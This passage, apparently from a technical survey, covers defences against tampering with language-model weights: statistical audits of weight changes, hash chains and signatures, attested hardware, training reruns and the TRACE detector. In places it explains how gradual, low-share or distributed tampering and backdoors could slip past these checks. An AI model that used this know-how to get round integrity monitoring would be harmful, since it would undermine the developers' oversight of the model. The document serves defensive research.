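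Weights that change together may also belong to different layers. *GPart* (Mandica, Brzozowski and colleagues, 2026) presents a benign fine-tuning method that randomly divides weights across the whole model into groups and gives every weight in a group the same shift. On the small language model RoBERTa-base, it trained only 23,040 shifts, each shared by about 600 weights, and came within a point of full fine-tuning on four language tasks. So shifts shared by scattered weights can be enough to teach a model a task. A monitor that averages over layers would mix many of these groups together.

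In practice, the defender has to estimate the harmful direction from real models, as described in the section on auditing the total weight change. An imperfect estimate reduces the signal in proportion to its cosine similarity with the true direction. At a similarity of 0.3, the projection moves by 3 standard deviations instead of 10. With a randomly guessed direction, it moves by about 0.01 standard deviations.

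The assumption of independent noise matters just as much. Suppose that in clean updates every pair of weights has a correlation of 0.0001. Nobody would notice this in a single pair, but over a million weights it raises the standard deviation of the projection from 1 to about 10. The tampering then moves the projection by 1 standard deviation instead of 10, and the movement in the sum of squared cluster scores falls from 2.2 to about 0.7.

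Real updates probably don't meet this assumption, since training changes many weights together to improve at the same task. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that harmless fine-tuning moved models steadily in the danger directions, where a defender needs the noise to be low. For a valid test, the defender has to base the noise estimate on how far clean updates move along the harmful direction, rather than calculate it from the movement of single weights.

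When the correlations are known, statisticians can remove them before testing by transforming the data so that the noise becomes independent, as Arias-Castro and colleagues describe. This isn't practical for a million separate weights, which have about 500 billion variances and correlations. A set of 1,000 cluster scores has only about 500,000, but the defender would still need records of more than 1,000 clean updates to estimate them all without further assumptions.

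### A few large shifts or many small ones

The best test also depends on how many weights or clusters the tampering affects. A change of length 10, in the units of the example, could move one weight by 10, four weights by 5 each, a hundred weights by 1 each, or a million by 0.01 each. The per-parameter limit would almost always catch the change to one weight and would catch the change to four about 85% of the time, but it would do no better than chance on the other two. A sum of squares over all million weights would move by 0.07 standard deviations in every case, so it would miss even the single large shift.

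Arias-Castro and colleagues compare a sum-of-squares test with a test of the largest score in a general setting. To detect one shifted score among p, the sum-of-squares test needs a shift of about p^(1/4) standard deviations, while the largest-score test needs only about √(2 log p). For a million scores, these shifts are about 32 and 5.3 standard deviations. The sum-of-squares test does better when many scores shift.

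Between these cases, neither test is ideal, because too few scores have shifted to affect the sum much and none has shifted far enough to stand out. In *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, Donoho and Jin (2004) analyse a test for this range, based on an idea of the statistician John Tukey. In Tukey's story, a young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5 on average.

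The test, called higher criticism, makes the same comparison at many levels of significance. At each level α, it compares the share of scores that are significant with the share expected by chance, and then takes the largest gap:

HC = max over α of √n (share significant at α − α) / √(α(1 − α)),

where n is the number of scores. It doesn't require the defender to know how many scores have shifted or by how much.

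The theory divides the cases by how many scores have shifted. Its exact results apply as n grows without limit, so the numbers here are only a rough guide.

| Test that suits the case | Shifted scores, out of 1,000,000 | Shifted scores, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of squares | more than 1,000 | more than 32 |
| Higher criticism | 32 to 1,000 | 6 to 32 |
| Largest score, or higher criticism | fewer than 32 | fewer than 6 |

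Donoho and Jin also ran a simulation with a million scores, in which they replaced 1,000 of the clean scores with ones shifted by about 2.04 standard deviations. The shifted scores don't stand out individually, since the largest clean scores reach about 5. According to their theory, the best place to look is at twice the shift, about 4.07. A clean set would have about 23 scores above that level, and the shifted scores add about 21 more, an excess of more than 4 standard deviations in the count.

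A sum of squares also does well on the same data, moving by about 2.9 standard deviations, while a limit on the largest score would raise an alarm only about 43% of the time. Higher criticism has no clear advantage over the sum here because it has to allow for the many levels it searches. This is expected, since 1,000 shifted scores in a million is right on the border between the two ranges.

With few scores or small shifts, the theory can be too optimistic. Donoho and Jin calculated the expected excess for shifts of about 1.2 to 1.5 standard deviations, with the number of shifted scores again on this border. Even with ten billion scores, the excess was still slightly below higher criticism's typical value on clean data. They also warn that the single most extreme score can dominate the result, and recommend leaving out any score with a p-value below 1/n, which is 0.001 for 1,000 clusters.

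When tampering is spread evenly over the whole model (the first row of the table) and the harmful direction is unknown, the sum of squared cluster scores is the natural test. But a defender can't be sure the tampering is even, and if it affects only a few layers, higher criticism or the largest cluster score may be better. A reasonable compromise is to run the sum and higher criticism, each with a false-alarm rate of 2.5%, which keeps the combined rate at or below 5%.

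Cluster size involves a similar compromise. Large clusters average out more noise, which helps when all their weights shift together, but they dilute a change to only a few weights. If ten weights in a cluster of 1,000 each shift by 3 standard deviations, the cluster's score moves by only 0.95.

### Testing the change that the model will use

All these tests work only if the defender measures the actual weight change. A LoRA file contains two thin matrices, B and A, and the defender has to multiply them to get the change to the model, BA. A monitor that checks the two matrices separately can both miss tampering and raise false alarms.

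A limit on single parameters can also raise an alarm when the model hasn't changed. Doubling every number in B and halving every number in A changes both matrices but leaves their product, and therefore the model, the same. Mandica and colleagues point out that a measurement that differs between such equivalent pairs describes how the change is split into two matrices, not the change itself.

Missing a harmful change is more dangerous than flagging a harmless one. Dong, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Low Rank Comes with Low Security* that when several participants train LoRA updates, the two matrices in an update can each look normal while their product is harmful.

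Testing the product BA solves this, and it can be done with little computation. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) uses the singular value decomposition, which breaks a matrix into separate directions and gives the strength of each. All pairs of matrices with the same product have the same strengths, and the same directions apart from their signs and any ties in strength. To avoid computing the full product, *W2T* first splits each thin matrix into a set of perpendicular directions and a small square matrix. Multiplying the two small matrices gives another small matrix with the same strengths as BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix and LoRA at rank 8, the paper's formulas give about 0.5 million operations instead of 134 million.

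Their experiments suggest that this makes LoRA changes easier to interpret. They trained several kinds of neural network to predict, from LoRA weights alone, how well a LoRA-tuned model would score on a set of science questions. The average error was 0.32 percentage points for the network that used the decomposed product, and between 0.77 and 1.29 for those that used the raw matrices. But in a separate task, finding LoRA files trained for similar purposes, two methods that used the raw matrices did better on mathematics. All of these files came from ordinary training, so the experiments don't show how well the approach would reveal tampering.

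When a developer applies several LoRA updates in turn, the total change is the sum of each update's B matrix multiplied by its A matrix. Adding up the B matrices and the A matrices first and then multiplying gives a different result, because it also pairs each update's B with the other updates' A. Two rank-8 updates can add up to a rank-16 change, so the total can exceed a rank limit that each update meets. In shared training, a coordinator that averages the B and A matrices separately should multiply the averages and test the result, since that product is what will change the model.

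## Securing the record of authorised changes

All the tests in the previous section compare a model's weights with an earlier copy, so they fail if an attacker can alter that copy. The defender's first task is therefore to secure the record. Any change outside the approved process should leave a mismatch that the attacker can't hide, and the defender should be able to trace every approved change to a person and a set of training data.

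### Hashes for weights that should stay the same

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, such as 256 bits, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing a single bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash, in an unpredictable pattern. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different files with the same hash.

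Hashing makes small changes easy to detect in a model whose weights should stay fixed. Comparing hashes tests whether two files are identical, however little the weights have changed, so altering one bit of one weight produces as clear a mismatch as replacing the whole model. If an attacker splits a change into thousands of pieces, the first piece changes the hash.

*VerIDeep* (He, Zhang and Lee, 2018) points out that a dishonest cloud host can report that a model is intact when it isn't. The defender should therefore compute the hash directly from the weights rather than rely on the host's report, and keep the approved hash where people who can write to the weights can't change it. Harmless conversions, such as rounding the weights to 8 bits to save memory, also change the hash. Each converted version needs its own approved hash, and someone has to check that the engineers changed nothing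 else.

Hashing billions of weights in sequence is slow. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) speed it up in *Trusting What You Cannot See* by cutting each array of numbers into chunks, hashing the chunks in parallel on the graphics processor, and then hashing the list of results. If the defender also keeps a separate hash for each layer, a mismatch shows which layer changed.

### Signatures and chains for weights that change

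Every legitimate update produces a new hash, so the defender needs a way to tell which new hashes someone has approved, such as a digital signature. The approver uses a private key to compute a signature from the hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key produced that signature for that hash. The servers that run the model can then refuse to load weights whose hash lacks a valid signature. Requiring signatures from two people makes it harder for an insider to approve a harmful update alone.

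But an insider with a signing key could still replace an old checkpoint, sign the replacement and delete the original. Nagaraj proposes linking the hashes in a chain to prevent this:

h₀ = Hash(θ₀), and hₜ = Hash(θₜ ‖ hₜ₋₁ ‖ Hash(Bₜ)),

where θₜ stands for the weights after update t, Bₜ is the batch of training data for that update, and ‖ means joining the items end to end. Because each hash includes the previous one, it depends on the entire history up to that point.

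Nagaraj demonstrated the chain on the 24-weight classifier from the previous section, trained for ten steps. After recording the hashes, Nagaraj simulated an attacker who adds 0.01 to the weights saved at step 3 and recomputes the chain from there. The hash for step 3 changed because the weights had changed. Each later hash changed too, because it includes the hash before it, so the eight hashes for steps 3 to 10 no longer matched the recorded ones. This follows from the hash function, so the result would be the same for a large language model.

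However, the attacker's recomputed chain is internally consistent. The defender can detect the tampering only by comparing the chain's last hash with a saved copy of the original. The defender should therefore send each hash, as soon as it is computed, to an append-only log that the training staff don't control. The hashes for 200 updates take up only 6,400 bytes. The checkpoints need far more storage: at two bytes per weight, 200 copies of a model with 8 billion weights take up 3.2 terabytes. Without the checkpoints, the defender could still detect a rewritten record but couldn't examine the weight changes.

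To keep the log short, Nagaraj suggests adding an entry only when the model's answers to a fixed set of inputs have changed by a certain amount. In simulations of 500 training steps, a frozen model produced no entries, a slowly changing one 29 and a fast-changing one 128. Recording every authorised update seems safer against gradual tampering, because an update that barely changes those answers could still be part of an attack. Hashes also take little compute and storage.

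A chain protects only the history. If an attacker alters the weights at step 3 before anyone hashes them, the chain will record the altered weights as genuine. The chain still helps against a slow attack, because a defender who becomes suspicious months later can find out when the attack began, who signed the updates and which data went into them. Jin and colleagues give the example of an employee who adds malicious examples to the training data and removes them after training. If the chain includes a hash of each batch, the cleaned data will not match the recorded hashes.

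### What a valid record leaves open

A valid signature shows who approved an update, but not what the update does. The approver may be the attacker, or may have signed in good faith after a review that missed the harmful examples. To find out what an authorised update does, the defender has to audit the weight change itself, which the next section covers.

The weights in the file may also differ from the weights in use. A server copies the weights from disk into memory when it starts and may then run for weeks. If an intruder changes the copy in memory, the file and its hash stay the same. The defender can reduce this risk by regularly hashing the weights in memory, but an intruder who controls the server could falsify the result. Nagaraj also considers a dishonest operator who reports the hash of one model and serves another.

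Attested hardware is meant to solve this problem. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a processor that runs code the machine's operator cannot read or alter. It can also produce an attestation, which is a report of what it has loaded, signed with a key built into the hardware. Nagaraj proposes running both training and serving inside such an environment. The environment would sign the hashes of the previous weights, the weight change and the training batch at each update. It would also sign every answer together with the hash of the current weights.

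The guarantee holds only if nobody has broken the hardware's protection, users reject unsigned answers, and nobody alters the answers after they leave the protected environment. Nagaraj therefore recommends testing the answers users actually receive, in addition to attestation.

Limited memory and slow training are also obstacles. The processor that Jin and colleagues used had 16 gigabytes of protected memory, too little to train a model with 8 billion weights. Training even a much smaller image model entirely inside the protected environment took 211 seconds instead of 7. Some graphics processors now offer similar protection, but Jin and colleagues describe support for it as inconsistent.

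### Rerunning parts of the training

A cheaper approach is to train at full speed on ordinary hardware and rerun parts of the training later to check them. Jin and colleagues built a system called AFTUNE that does this for clients who don't trust their cloud provider, but a developer could use it internally, with an independent security team in the client's role.

AFTUNE divides training into blocks, each covering a few neighbouring layers for a few steps. The provider saves the weights at the start and end of each block, along with the activations and gradients that pass between it and its neighbours, and sends the client their hashes. The client then picks some blocks at random. The provider must send the hashes before it knows which blocks these are, because otherwise it could tamper only with blocks that won't be checked. For each chosen block, protected hardware loads the saved starting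 state, checks it against the hashes, repeats the computation and compares the result with the saved one. Since each block starts where the previous one ended, the blocks form a chain back to the original weights and the client's own data.

AFTUNE can expose anyone who edits the weights between training steps or trains on undeclared data. It doesn't help if the approved data are harmful, because it would confirm only that the provider had trained on them correctly.

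Keeping these records slowed the fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 8B by 21% and took up 146 gigabytes for 2,048 training examples. With AdamW, the training algorithm that most developers use, the figures were 33% and 207 gigabytes. Without AdamW, checking one block of four layers and eight steps took 48 seconds. The run had well over 100 blocks, so checking them all in sequence would take nearly two hours, compared with about a minute for the original training. The client can check blocks in parallel or check only a sample.

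The chance of catching an attack by sampling depends on how many blocks it affects. If the client checks a share π of the blocks and the attacker has altered k of them, the chance that the sample includes at least one altered block is about

1 − (1 − π)ᵏ.

Checking 10% of the blocks would find at least one altered block 99.5% of the time if 50 were altered, but only 10% of the time if one was. Jin and colleagues therefore expect attackers to concentrate their changes in as few blocks as possible. A gradual attacker spreads changes across many blocks, so an audit would probably check some of the altered ones, but it would still have to detect the small change in each.

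### Numerical error

Recognising a small change is difficult because an honest rerun rarely gives exactly the same weights. Computers round numbers after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and different processors use different orders. AFTUNE therefore accepts a block if the relative difference

‖θ′ − θ‖ / ‖θ‖

is below a set tolerance, where θ stands for the saved weights and θ′ for the recomputed ones. Longer blocks need a higher tolerance, because the rounding errors build up.

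Jin and colleagues tested whether an attacker could hide a harmful change within this tolerance. They first measured the rounding error in honest reruns that used a common 16-bit number format. Then they searched for the smallest weight change that would plant a backdoor or make the model give a wrong answer to a chosen input. To keep the change as small as possible, they let it affect all the weights and required it to work on only one example. Even so, the smallest successful changes were orders of magnitude larger than the rounding error.

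They also tested two published methods for planting backdoors in Llama 3.1 8B by editing four of its layers. Both edits produced large deviations in the affected blocks, so a client who checked those blocks would have detected the tampering.

AFTUNE had a much smaller margin when checking a model's answers than when checking its training. In the 16-bit format, many of the harmful changes to activations were about as small as the rounding error, so it was nearly impossible to set a reliable tolerance. Using 32-bit numbers reduced the error by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 and restored a clear gap.

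### Does the margin survive a gradual attack?

In these experiments, the attacker made the whole harmful change at once. Jin and colleagues didn't test a change spread over many blocks, which would probably shrink the margin.

Suppose the smallest harmful change is 1,000 times the tolerance. If an attacker splits it into 100 equal parts and makes one in each successive block of training steps, each part is still ten times the tolerance, and a check would detect it. If the attacker uses 1,000 parts, each is no larger than the tolerance, and the check would miss it. At eight steps per block, that would take 8,000 training steps, which is plausible for a model that its developer updates for months. Spreading the change across layers as well would help the attacker little, because the changes in the experiment already covered the whole model.

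The parts can add up unnoticed because each check starts from the saved weights at the beginning of its block. Those weights already include the earlier tampering, so the audit treats it as correct. Jin and colleagues note that if a tampered block escapes checking, its hashes become the new basis for checking its neighbours. The same applies to a block that passes because its change is below the tolerance. A stepwise comparison like this, in which the defender compares each checkpoint only with the one before it, cannot reveal the total change.

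This kind of attack may be harder than the arithmetic suggests. Later training may undo some of the parts, and changes much smaller than the rounding step can vanish when the computer saves the weights. Removing refusals in general may also require a larger change than altering the answer to one input. But the margin of 1,000 is only illustrative, and a smaller one would require fewer parts.

The best remedy would be to eliminate the tolerance. If the auditor reruns the training on the same type of hardware, with software that always performs operations in the same order, the result can match the original bit for bit. The auditor could then compare hashes, which would reveal even the smallest unauthorised change. Parts of AFTUNE already rely on exact reruns, although some operations have no version that always gives the same result. A developer with its own hardware can do this more easily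 than a client whose auditor uses a different processor.

Where exact reruns aren't possible, the auditor could save the difference θ′ − θ from each block and add up the differences, instead of recording only that the block passed. Over 1,000 blocks, a steady push in one direction would grow 1,000-fold, while independent rounding errors would grow only about 32-fold. But the rounding errors may not be independent, since two types of processor could differ in the same way each time. The auditor would need to measure this on honest training runs first.

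### Repairing stored weights

Hashes can show that a file has changed, but they can't repair it. Duan and colleagues built PARDEF, a defence intended to keep a model working after an attacker has altered its stored weights. It is meant to cover the sparse, continuous and structured attacks described earlier.

PARDEF first uses a secret key to reorder and rescale the model's internal channels. This doesn't change the model's answers, but it makes it harder for someone who obtains the file to work out which weights matter most. PARDEF then rounds the weights to 8 bits and stores them with an error-correcting code, which contains enough extra information to repair limited damage when the model loads. If PARDEF can't repair the damage, it doesn't load the model. While the model runs, PARDEF adds a little random noise to the weights, runs each input five times and averages the results. If the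 answer is still uncertain, it runs the input 25 more times and takes a vote.

Duan and colleagues tested PARDEF on six combinations of image classifier and dataset, against attackers who knew how the defence worked and targeted several of its parts together. The table shows the share of previously correct predictions that the attacks made wrong.

| Attack | Without the defence | With the defence |
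|---|---|---|
| Sparse | 71–85% | 42–50% |
| Structured | 80–93% | 49–70% |
| Continuous | 20–59% | 10–24% |

The defence helped against all three attacks but stopped none of them. In a separate test without these defence-aware attackers, repeated runs with noise were the most important protection against continuous attacks, which most resemble gradual distributed tampering. Removing these runs raised the attacks' success rate on one model from 16% to 42%.

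Duan and colleagues exclude changes made in memory after the model has loaded, because these bypass the error-correcting code. They found that flipping 75 bits gave an attack success rate of 44–49% in the stored file and 68–75% in memory.

The largest image model in the PARDEF experiments had about 22 million weights. Even if the results carried over to language models, PARDEF would add little to detecting altered files, since a trusted hash already exposes every change. It is more useful where a model has to keep running despite damage. It offers no protection against tampering through authorised updates, because it would encode the tampered weights like any others.

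### Early fingerprints for hosted models

A customer who can only send queries to a hosted model can't hash its weights, so researchers developed sensitive inputs, whose answers are likely to change if anyone alters the weights. The customer records the model's answers to these inputs before uploading it, and later checks whether the hosted model still gives the same ones.

He et al. adjusted ordinary images to make the model's output as sensitive as possible to changes in its weights, while keeping the images natural enough that the host wouldn't recognise them as a test. On a face-recognition network with a planted backdoor, two of these images revealed the change 99.8% of the time, and three revealed it every time. The other networks in the study had at most seven layers.

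In *TamperNN*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) chose inputs close to the boundary between two classes, where a slight change in the weights can change the label the network assigns. They worked mainly with digit-recognition networks of fewer than a million weights. Their inputs were much more sensitive than ordinary test images to compression, further training and planted backdoors. However, after very light compression of one network, none of the 100 inputs changed label, even though the network's accuracy had fallen by 0.02%.

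Later work produced more sensitive inputs. In *Decision-based iterative fragile watermarking for model integrity verification*, Yin, Yin and colleagues (2023) adjusted images until the model gave every label about the same probability, then added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.0001 to every weight. The noise changed the labels of 82% of their inputs on a digit-recognition network and 70% on a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, but only 22% on a network with 200 classes.

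All three teams tested image classifiers, which normally give the same image the same label every time, so a different label is evidence of a change. A hosted language model can answer the same prompt differently because of random sampling or rounding, and a customer would have to allow for that. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a malicious change from a harmless update, so the customer has to make new test images after every update.

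## Auditing the total weight change

A defender with a secure record can subtract the reference copy from a new checkpoint and try to judge the update from the difference, without running the model or seeing the training data. The simplest audits measure how far the weights moved. More specific ones examine the direction they moved. TRACE, the one with the best results so far, compares that direction with those of fine-tuning runs whose purpose the defender knows.

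Studies usually rate such audits by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen tampered model higher than a randomly chosen clean one. AUROC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for perfect detection.

### The size of the change

The crudest statistic is the Euclidean length of the whole weight change. It includes every weight but mostly measures how much training took place. In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to comply with harmful requests, to refuse them, or to do ordinary tasks, and saved checkpoints after 10 to 200 steps. The length grew substantially with training in all three cases.

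The length of the total weight change became less useful for distinguishing models trained on some or all harmful examples from models trained only on harmless ones as the harmful share fell. The AUROC was 0.963 when all the examples were harmful, 0.605 when 5% were, and 0.500, which is chance level, when 1% were. A patient attacker would keep the harmful share low, so the length would give little warning. It is still worth recording because it takes very little computation and would reveal an update much larger than its stated purpose requires.

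### The distribution of weights in each matrix

*SilentCall* tests each weight matrix separately with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic. For any value, the share of the matrix's weights below it may differ before and after the update. The KS statistic is the largest such difference across all values. The study computed it on 100,000 weights from each matrix and took the highest result in the whole model.

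| Model size | Clean control | Poisoned model | Ratio | Ratio after equal training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion weights | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 | 1.95 |
| 8 billion weights | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 | 1.25 |

The last column corrects for the length of training, since the poisoned models had trained for about 400 steps and the controls for 200. The poisoned models' weights still changed more, so either the harmful data contributed or the runs differed by chance. Chance is hard to rule out because the team trained only one clean control for each model size, which doesn't show how much clean runs vary. The study's suggested alarm threshold is a ratio of 1.3, which the larger model would not have reached after equal training. A defender using this test should train several controls with the suspect model's training recipe.

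The test is also poorly suited to thin changes. It compares the overall spread of the weights before and after, not each weight with its own earlier value, so the statistic would stay at zero if the weights were merely rearranged. If the weights in a matrix follow a bell curve and an update moves each one by a random amount, typically 1% of the curve's standard deviation, the curve widens by 0.005% and the KS statistic is about 0.00001. Sampling could easily hide such a small value, since chance alone would typically give about 0.004 if the auditor sampled 100,000 weights separately from each copy instead of using the same positions in both. Subtracting one copy from the other first avoids both problems, because it preserves the movement of every weight.

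### The main directions of the change

An auditor can use the singular value decomposition, described earlier, to find the strongest directions of the change to each matrix. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) argues that these directions correspond to behaviours that the model learned in fine-tuning. An update changes a matrix's output mostly along its strongest directions, so when an input brings out a new behaviour, the model's activations should align unusually closely with these directions.

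Their monitor takes the 20 strongest output directions from each of two matrices in every layer. While the model runs, it tracks how closely the activations align with each direction and flags any input whose alignment falls outside the range seen so far. In nine sets of backdoored models, it flagged between 56% and 100% of inputs containing a trigger and at most about 1% of normal inputs. In three models trained to forget certain topics, it flagged between 36% and 95% of questions about those topics.

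The false alarms become rarer with use. After n − 1 normal inputs, the chance that the next one sets a new high or low in a given direction is at most 2/n. With t directions, the chance of a false alarm is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 monitored directions, so guaranteeing a false alarm rate of at most 1% could take 256,000 normal inputs.

This monitor evaluates inputs, not checkpoints, so its results don't show a defender whether to accept an update. The directions can help with that decision because they can suggest what the model learned from the update. When Zhong and Raghunathan examined commercial models, they found signs of training on marketing strategies and on prompts for the image generator Midjourney. They confirmed several findings in the published training data of one model, OLMo.

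A thinly spread harmful change might not be among the strongest directions, especially if a legitimate update is much larger. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* found that in three full fine-tunes of a small model, the top 16 directions held only 15–19% of the squared length of the change to one kind of matrix in a typical layer. LoRA limits the number of directions a change can have, which may be why Zhong and Raghunathan's monitor worked better on LoRA models than on fully fine-tuned ones.

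### Spectral statistics

An auditor can also summarise how the strength of a change is distributed over its directions. One such summary is the stable rank,

(σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²,

where σ₁ is the strength of the strongest direction, σ₂ that of the next, and so on. It equals 1 if the whole change lies in one direction, and rises as the change spreads more evenly over several.

*Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (Paul, 2026) computed statistics like this for 38 LoRA updates to Llama 3.2 3B, along with measures of size and of alignment with an average healthy update. A simple classifier trained on these numbers separated healthy from harmful updates with an AUROC of 1.00.

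That perfect score is weaker evidence than it appears, because the test set held only 11 updates. Paul had also made the healthy updates by training on example answers and the harmful ones by other methods, so the classifier may have learned to recognise the method instead of the harm. A fairer comparison used two groups of updates, both made by direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one of two answers. In one group the model was trained to prefer harmful answers, and in the other, unhelpful ones. The AUROC was again 1.00, but the test set held only five updates.

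Size did not help tell these two groups apart. In a pilot with six updates, statistics about the distribution of strengths separated the groups perfectly, while measures of size had an AUROC of 0.275. After the same number of training steps, updates trained for different goals were the same size.

A classifier trained on the preference-optimised updates failed completely on updates made by a method it hadn't seen. Paul built these by writing a chosen direction into the weights without any training. The classifier rated every one of them as healthier than every harmful update it had learned from, an AUROC of 0.00, so an auditor relying on it would have trusted them most. They weren't realistic attacks, because the resulting models could not produce coherent text.

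### How TRACE works

Bao and colleagues' method, TRACE, compares an unknown update directly with examples of harmful and harmless fine-tuning. The defender first trains three sets of reference updates from the same trusted model. In one set the model learns to comply with harmful requests, in another to refuse them, and in the third to handle ordinary chat, mathematics and coding. Bao and colleagues trained 16 updates per set, each on 64 examples for 100 steps, but four to eight per set gave nearly the same results.

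The similarity between two weight changes i and j is the inner product summed over all the audited matrices:

K(i, j) = Σₘ ⟨ΔWᵢₘ, ΔWⱼₘ⟩.

For each matrix m, the auditor multiplies every entry of one change by the matching entry of the other and adds up the products. Adding these totals over all the matrices gives K, which is positive if the two changes point in similar directions and near zero if they are unrelated. The main experiments used the query and value matrices from the attention layers. For LoRA updates, the auditor can compute K exactly from the thin matrices without multiplying them out.

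The next step is to average the changes in each set. Call the averages C for compliance, S for refusal and B for ordinary tasks. TRACE combines the two harmless averages into one, N = (S + B)/2. It then looks for two numbers, c and n, that make

c · C + n · N

as close as possible to the update under audit. Neither number may be negative. The score is the harmful part of this fit:

score = c / (c + n).

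If the best fit has c = 0.2 and n = 0.6, for example, the score is 0.25. This describes where the update lies between two known kinds of change, and is not an estimate of the fraction of training examples that were harmful.

Harmful and harmless fine-tuning share some effects, and fitting both references together keeps those effects from counting as harm. In one comparison, the ratio distinguished compliance training from refusal training with an AUROC of 0.990, while c alone reached 0.892. The ratio also doesn't depend on the update's size, because doubling an update doubles both c and n. A small update can therefore score as high as a large one, as long as random variation doesn't obscure its direction.

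Summing over matrices helps detect a change spread across the model. Suppose the audit covers 64 matrices, and tampering raises each one's similarity to the harmful reference by 0.3 standard deviations of its normal variation. No single matrix would look unusual. But if the matrices vary independently, their sum rises by 0.3 × √64, or 2.4 of its own standard deviations. As in the projection tests described earlier, small shifts toward harm add up instead of canceling, because the inner product keeps their signs.

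Bao and colleagues found that harmful training leaves traces throughout the model. Auditing an evenly spaced quarter of the layers gave almost the same results as auditing all of them.

### What the score measures

To test the score, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned four models with 7 to 8 billion weights on 19 mixtures of harmful and ordinary examples, ranging from 0% to 100% harmful. They fine-tuned each model ten times on each mixture, producing 760 fine-tuned models. A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the scores ordered the fine-tuned models exactly by the share of harmful examples in their training data. The correlations were between 0.986 and 0.992 for these models, and 0.994 and 0.960 for models with 14 and 32 billion weights, respectively.

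Training on more harmful examples also exposes a model to more harmful questions, so the score might have reflected the topic of the training data rather than the behaviour the model learned. To test this, Bao and colleagues trained pairs of models on the same questions and the same ordinary examples, in the same order and with the same random seed. The only difference was that one model learned to comply with the harmful questions and the other learned to refuse them. As the share of harmful questions rose, the complying models' scores also rose, while the refusing models' scores were much lower and generally declined. The score separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.988. This is the best evidence that an audit of the weights can detect what a model learned to do as well as the topic of its training data.

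The score depends mainly on the share of harmful examples, not their number. When Bao and colleagues kept the share fixed and varied the dataset from 50 to 200 examples, the score hardly changed. If an attacker spreads harmful examples over many updates, making up 1% of each, they also make up 1% of all the examples combined. The score of the total change would presumably stay near that of a single update, even as the damage grew.

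Low shares are where TRACE starts to struggle. The table shows its AUROC, averaged over the four models.

| Harmful share of training | Against models trained on ordinary data | Against matched models trained to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.718 | 0.843 |
| 2% | 0.843 | 0.955 |
| 5% | 0.995 | 0.998 |
| 10% | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Each of these datasets had only 100 examples, so a share of 1% was a single example, and even that left a trace. A more realistic test used 10,000 examples from 13 varied sources, with harmful shares from 0% to 10%. The original references still worked, with correlations of 0.979 for Llama and 0.992 for Qwen.

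At a harmful share of 1%, the complying model scored higher than its refusing twin in all three Llama pairs and all three Qwen pairs. That share was enough to make the models easier to attack. When Bao and colleagues used four automated methods to craft prompts that might get past refusals, the attack success rate was 38 percentage points higher for the complying Llama models than for their twins, and about 12 points higher for the complying Qwen models. So at this scale TRACE could detect a dangerous share of harmful data, though three pairs per model is a small sample.

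A high score is a reason to test a model further, but it doesn't show how dangerous the model is. Across 300 checkpoints, the rank correlation between the score and the attack success rate was between 0.72 and 0.93, depending on the model. Much of that correlation came from the obvious difference between harmful and harmless training. After Bao and colleagues adjusted for the type and stage of training, the correlations ranged from −0.18 to 0.52.

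The score also has no built-in threshold for raising an alarm. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the LoRA settings could shift all the models' scores up or down, though their order stayed nearly the same. Models trained on no harmful data averaged 0.103 at 14 billion weights and 0.150 at 32 billion. A defender therefore has to measure what clean updates score on their own model and training recipe.

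LoRA references can also be used to audit full fine-tuning, though with less margin than the results suggest. In three of the four models, the direction from harmless to harmful training was almost entirely different for the two methods, with cosine similarities of 0.003 to 0.006. The LoRA references still ordered those fully fine-tuned models with correlations of 0.92 to 0.97. Two random directions among that many weights would have a similarity of about 0.00004, so the signal is real, but it is faint and might disappear in a noisier series of updates.

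### TRACE against other detectors

Bao and colleagues compared TRACE with five other detectors. In the basic setting, the references and the audited models used the same kinds of data and training. The other settings were the matched control, a switch to a different harmful dataset, and entirely new data. The figures are AUROCs averaged over four models.

| Detector | Basic | Matched control | Different harmful dataset | New data |
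|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | 0.911 | 0.988 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Length of the change | 0.709 | 0.744 | 0.643 | 0.704 |
| CANARY (activations) | 0.676 | 0.661 | 0.734 | 0.727 |
| Spectral statistics | 0.640 | 0.681 | 0.632 | 0.664 |
| Singular vectors | 0.586 | 0.566 | 0.613 | 0.661 |
| PEFTGuard (trained classifier) | 0.435 | 0.152 | 0.333 | 0.353 |

TRACE did better on unfamiliar data than in the basic setting, probably because the tests on unfamiliar data left out the hardest cases, those with a harmful share below 5%.

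The other rows need more caution, because Bao and colleagues, who invented TRACE, also ran its competitors and had to alter several of them. Zhong and Raghunathan's method takes singular vectors from two matrices that the LoRA updates in this test never changed, and it flags inputs instead of scoring checkpoints, so Bao and colleagues applied it to other matrices and invented a score for it. Their version of the spectral audit used five statistics from a single layer, whereas Paul used all the layers and included measures of direction. They found no official code for CANARY, which compares activations, so they rebuilt it from its published description.

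The low figures for these methods therefore show only how the adapted versions performed on this task, not how well the originals perform on the tasks they were designed for. The result for the length of the change is more trustworthy because there is only one way to compute the length. TRACE also had an advantage over length, because its references included examples of the kind of harm it was meant to detect.

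### Harm of an unfamiliar kind

TRACE failed on a different kind of harm. Bao and colleagues trained backdoored models that gave toxic answers when a trigger word appeared. TRACE's AUROC was 0.232, so a backdoored model usually scored as less harmful than a clean one. The AUROC was 0.000 when a quarter or half of the training examples contained the backdoor.

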